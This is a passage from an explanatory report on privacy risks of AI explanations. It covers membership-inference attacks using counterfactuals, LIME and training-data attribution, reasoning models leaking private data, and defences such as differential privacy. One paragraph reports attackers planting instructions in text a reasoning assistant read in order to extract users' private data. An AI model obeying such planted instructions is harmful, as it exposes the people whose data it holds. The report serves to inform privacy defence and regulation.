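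| A counterfactual | 1 | 95% | 82% | 80% |
| Results for many altered copies, without explanations | About 10,000 | 87% | 80% | 89% |

LIME had looked safe in the earlier study, but Hamdache and colleagues used its numbers to estimate the distance to the decision boundary instead of measuring their spread. On the hospital data, though, LIME was no more useful than the crude rule that any record the model classifies correctly was in its training data. An attacker could also do about as well without a counterfactual as with one by sending thousands of queries, so the explanation mainly reduces the number of queries needed and makes the attack harder to notice. On the census data, every kind of explanation left the attacker close to 50%.

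Failing to find an explanation can also reveal that someone's record was in the training data. On the hospital data, the best counterfactual method succeeded for 96% of people outside the training data but only 78% of those in it, who tended to be too far from the decision boundary. A letter with the sentence "we could not find a change that would help you" would therefore be slight evidence that the recipient's record was used to train the model.

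*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had no access to the model, only a collection of counterfactuals it had given to other people and a small sample of similar data. On records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, the attack was tested on random pairs of one record from the training data and one from outside it, and it scored the training record higher in up to 69% of pairs. On the three other datasets, it did so in 49% to 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

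An attack whose average accuracy is near chance can still seriously harm a few people. On home-loan data, one version of the attack was right in only 53% of pairs, but with a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders as members, it correctly identified 4.7% of members. The counterfactuals in that version were real training records, chosen because they resembled the applicant and had received the better result.

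In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 attacks and found that no type of explanation was always unsafe and that fuller explanations did not always leak more. They also warn that a new attack may succeed because of a better algorithm, so its success rate does not show how much the explanation contributed. The cleanest test is to run the same attack with and without explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues came close to this with recordings of brain activity, and found that counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Some of their other attacks were right only 26% of the time, so the test records were probably not split evenly and 50% is not a reliable benchmark for guessing.

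### Explanations that cite past cases

A doctor might find it natural to hear that a model judged her patient high-risk because he resembled five earlier patients. Training-data attribution tries to supply such cases by estimating which training records most influenced an output. In a 2017 method by Koh and Liang, which Shokri and his co-authors also tested, the influence of a record on a case is

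influence = error on the case without the record − error on the case with it

If the model's error on a patient is 0.30, and retraining the model without one earlier patient's file raises the error to 0.42, that file has an influence of 0.12. The explanation shows the files with the largest influence, whether they raised or lowered the error.

When an explanation shows cases from the training data, an attacker can ask about a person and look for that person among them, without using statistics. This can work because a record often has a large influence on the model's result for itself. For models trained on 2,000 patients with diabetes, 33% of the patients appeared in their own explanation when it showed one case, 63% when it showed five and 75% when it showed ten. With census data and five cases, the figure was 21%. A match confirms that the person's record was in the training data, whereas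 an attack based on the spread of the numbers in an explanation only produces a guess.

People with unusual records were often more exposed, because the model has few similar cases to learn from. When explanations showed five cases, they revealed every child under ten in the hospital data, though each training set contained only about four. They revealed 70% of Asian American patients and 62% of white patients. The census model was an exception and exposed hardly anyone under 20. Still, an explanation meant to help people challenge discrimination could expose members of the minorities who face it. Shokri and colleagues could also reconstruct training sets. When each record contained many facts, they recovered almost all of the records by choosing new queries that were not influenced by the records they had already found. When records contained few facts, they used each revealed record as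 the next query and recovered significant parts of the set.

### What attribution could offer a regulator

Despite these risks, training-data attribution could help explain why a model learned a pattern, a question other explanations leave open. Suppose a regulator finds that a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants from one district. A Shapley value can show how many points they lose because of the district, but not why the model learned to subtract them. If the most influential training files all came from a single branch that had recorded ordinary late payments as defaults, the regulator would have found a fault the lender could correct. Mislabelled records often do have an unusually strong influence on a model.

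The exact calculation is practical only for small models. The researchers retrained a simple logistic regression once for each of 2,000 records, which took a few hours. A hospital with a million records would need a million retrainings, and no developer could do that for a large language model. Approximations avoid the retraining, but checking one properly means removing the records it identifies and training the model again, which few people can afford to do for a large model. Removing one record may also change a large model less than random variation between training runs does. A regulator should therefore treat a list of influential records as leads to investigate.

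Releasing the influence scores without the files would not fully solve the privacy problem. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that identifies training records from how strongly each record influences the model's result for that same record. The attack needs access to the training process, which an auditor might have but a customer would not.

### Private text in answers and reasoning

Language models can disclose records more directly. They learn to predict the next word of their training text, and memorising an unusual passage is sometimes the easiest way to do so. Someone who types the opening of such a passage may get the rest. If a hospital trained a model on doctors' letters, an answer about one patient could include part of another patient's letter. A reader would have to compare the answer with the training text to know whether the details came from a real letter, because a model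 can also invent a realistic patient.

Written reasoning can expose the records a model receives while it works, which are separate from its training data. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models acting as personal assistants. The reasoning text, which people often assume stays internal, frequently contained the user's private data. Attackers could extract this data by planting instructions in text the model read, and some of the data reached the final answer by accident. Letting the models reason at greater length made their answers more cautious but put more private data in the reasoning.

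*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extended this to other people's protected records. In four families of models, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked a record from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed one in the reasoning, the answer or both. The larger of two Gemma 4 models exposed records in 3% of replies and the smaller in 16%. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

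*Loose Lips* (2026) had models exchange messages to complete tasks, and the reasoning versions of Qwen models generally leaked more than the ordinary versions. But a comparison of two small Qwen models showed that reasoning alone did not determine how much they leaked. Models that completed more of the task also tended to leak more.

A bank that stores the full reasoning text for an auditor to examine also stores extra copies of its customers' data. Deleting names from the text before the auditor sees it would help, but could remove a remark about an applicant that the auditor needs to find.

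### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main remedy with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person's record can change what a system releases. For every possible output,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The model can still learn that smokers fall ill more often, because it would learn that without any particular smoker's file.

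With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone was in the data starts with odds of 1 to 1. Whatever the system releases, those odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of about 73% (2.72 ÷ 3.72).

To train a model this way, the program calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise before updating the weights. The table shows the guarantee alongside the accuracy that Ezzeddine and colleagues measured for two models, one that reads brain recordings and one that locates people in buildings from Wi-Fi signals. Their version of the guarantee also has a tiny allowance for exceptions, which the percentages don't include.

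| ε | A 50% guess becomes at most | A 10% guess becomes at most | Accuracy, brain recordings | Accuracy, Wi-Fi location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 82% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 90% | 86% |
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 96% | 100% |

Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits. But a lender that advertises "differential privacy" with ε = 10 guarantees very little, so a regulator would need to ask for the value of ε.

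The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the protected model alone, including any number of explanations. It does not cover an explanation method that also uses the training records. Ezzeddine's team used a counterfactual method, NICE, that builds its suggestions from real records. This may partly explain why, at ε = 3, counterfactuals raised their attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. To extend the protection to such explanations, a developer has to protect those records too.

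### What the noise does to an explanation

Noise added during training changes the model, but an explanation can still describe the changed model exactly. In the experiment with brain recordings, the counterfactuals required changes of roughly the same size with and without the noise. Size is a limited test, since a counterfactual can require only a small change and still be useless to the person. The larger problem was that the model made more mistakes with the noise, and a faithful explanation of a wrong result does little to help a refused applicant. The review by Oksuz's team cites another study in which training with noise reduced leakage but substantially damaged both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

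Adding noise to the explanation doesn't change the decision, but it makes the stated reasons less accurate. The American applicant lost 22.5 points for her debt and 17.5 for her income. If the lender added independent random noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of 5 points to each number, the notice would name income as the main reason, instead of debt, about 24% of the time. If the lender drew fresh noise for every request, she could ask many times and average out the noise.

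Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) report a much better trade-off in *DeepLeak*. By adding noise, capping extreme values and hiding some of the numbers, they cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. They tested images, where a slightly blurred heat map still points to the same area. A short list of legally required reasons is easier to distort, because a small change can put a different factor at the top. Where the law requires accurate reasons, adding the noise during training is safer.

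### Limiting who sees what

A coarser explanation gives an attacker less to measure. The attack by Hamdache's team needs the full set of LIME numbers or the exact values in a counterfactual, and a US notice that lists only "level of debt" contains neither. A lender could also round a counterfactual, telling an applicant who needs €1,870 more income that she needs "about €2,000 more". She would still know what to aim for, provided that more income never counts against her. Removing the amount would protect the training data better, but would leave her with the kind of answer the Austrian authority rejected.

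Query limits stop an attacker who needs 10,000 queries per person, but they do little against one who needs a single explanation. Checking identities is more useful here, because a lender that explains results only to the applicant makes it harder to submit a stranger's record. If the lender also lets applicants test altered applications, it can restrict them to changing a few facts at a time. Neither measure would stop the attack that uses only counterfactuals collected from other customers.

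Explanations can also reveal the applicant's own data, and protecting the privacy of the training records does not prevent that. Suppose a lender's score includes 2 points for every €1,000 of income, and its reference applicant earns €30,000. If a letter gives income a Shapley value of −4, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the recipient earns €28,000. Researchers have recovered private inputs from Shapley values in this way, exactly for simple formulas and approximately for neural networks. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data by restricting access, encrypting them, setting deletion deadlines and logging who reads them.

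The most revealing material can go only to a court or supervisor, as the CJEU requires when an explanation would expose other people's data. A supervisor could run a training-data attribution on the lender's own computers and take away only the finding, such as that files from one branch were mislabelled. The applicant would learn why the model penalised her district without seeing her neighbours' loan records. She would have to trust the supervisor's account instead of the lender's.
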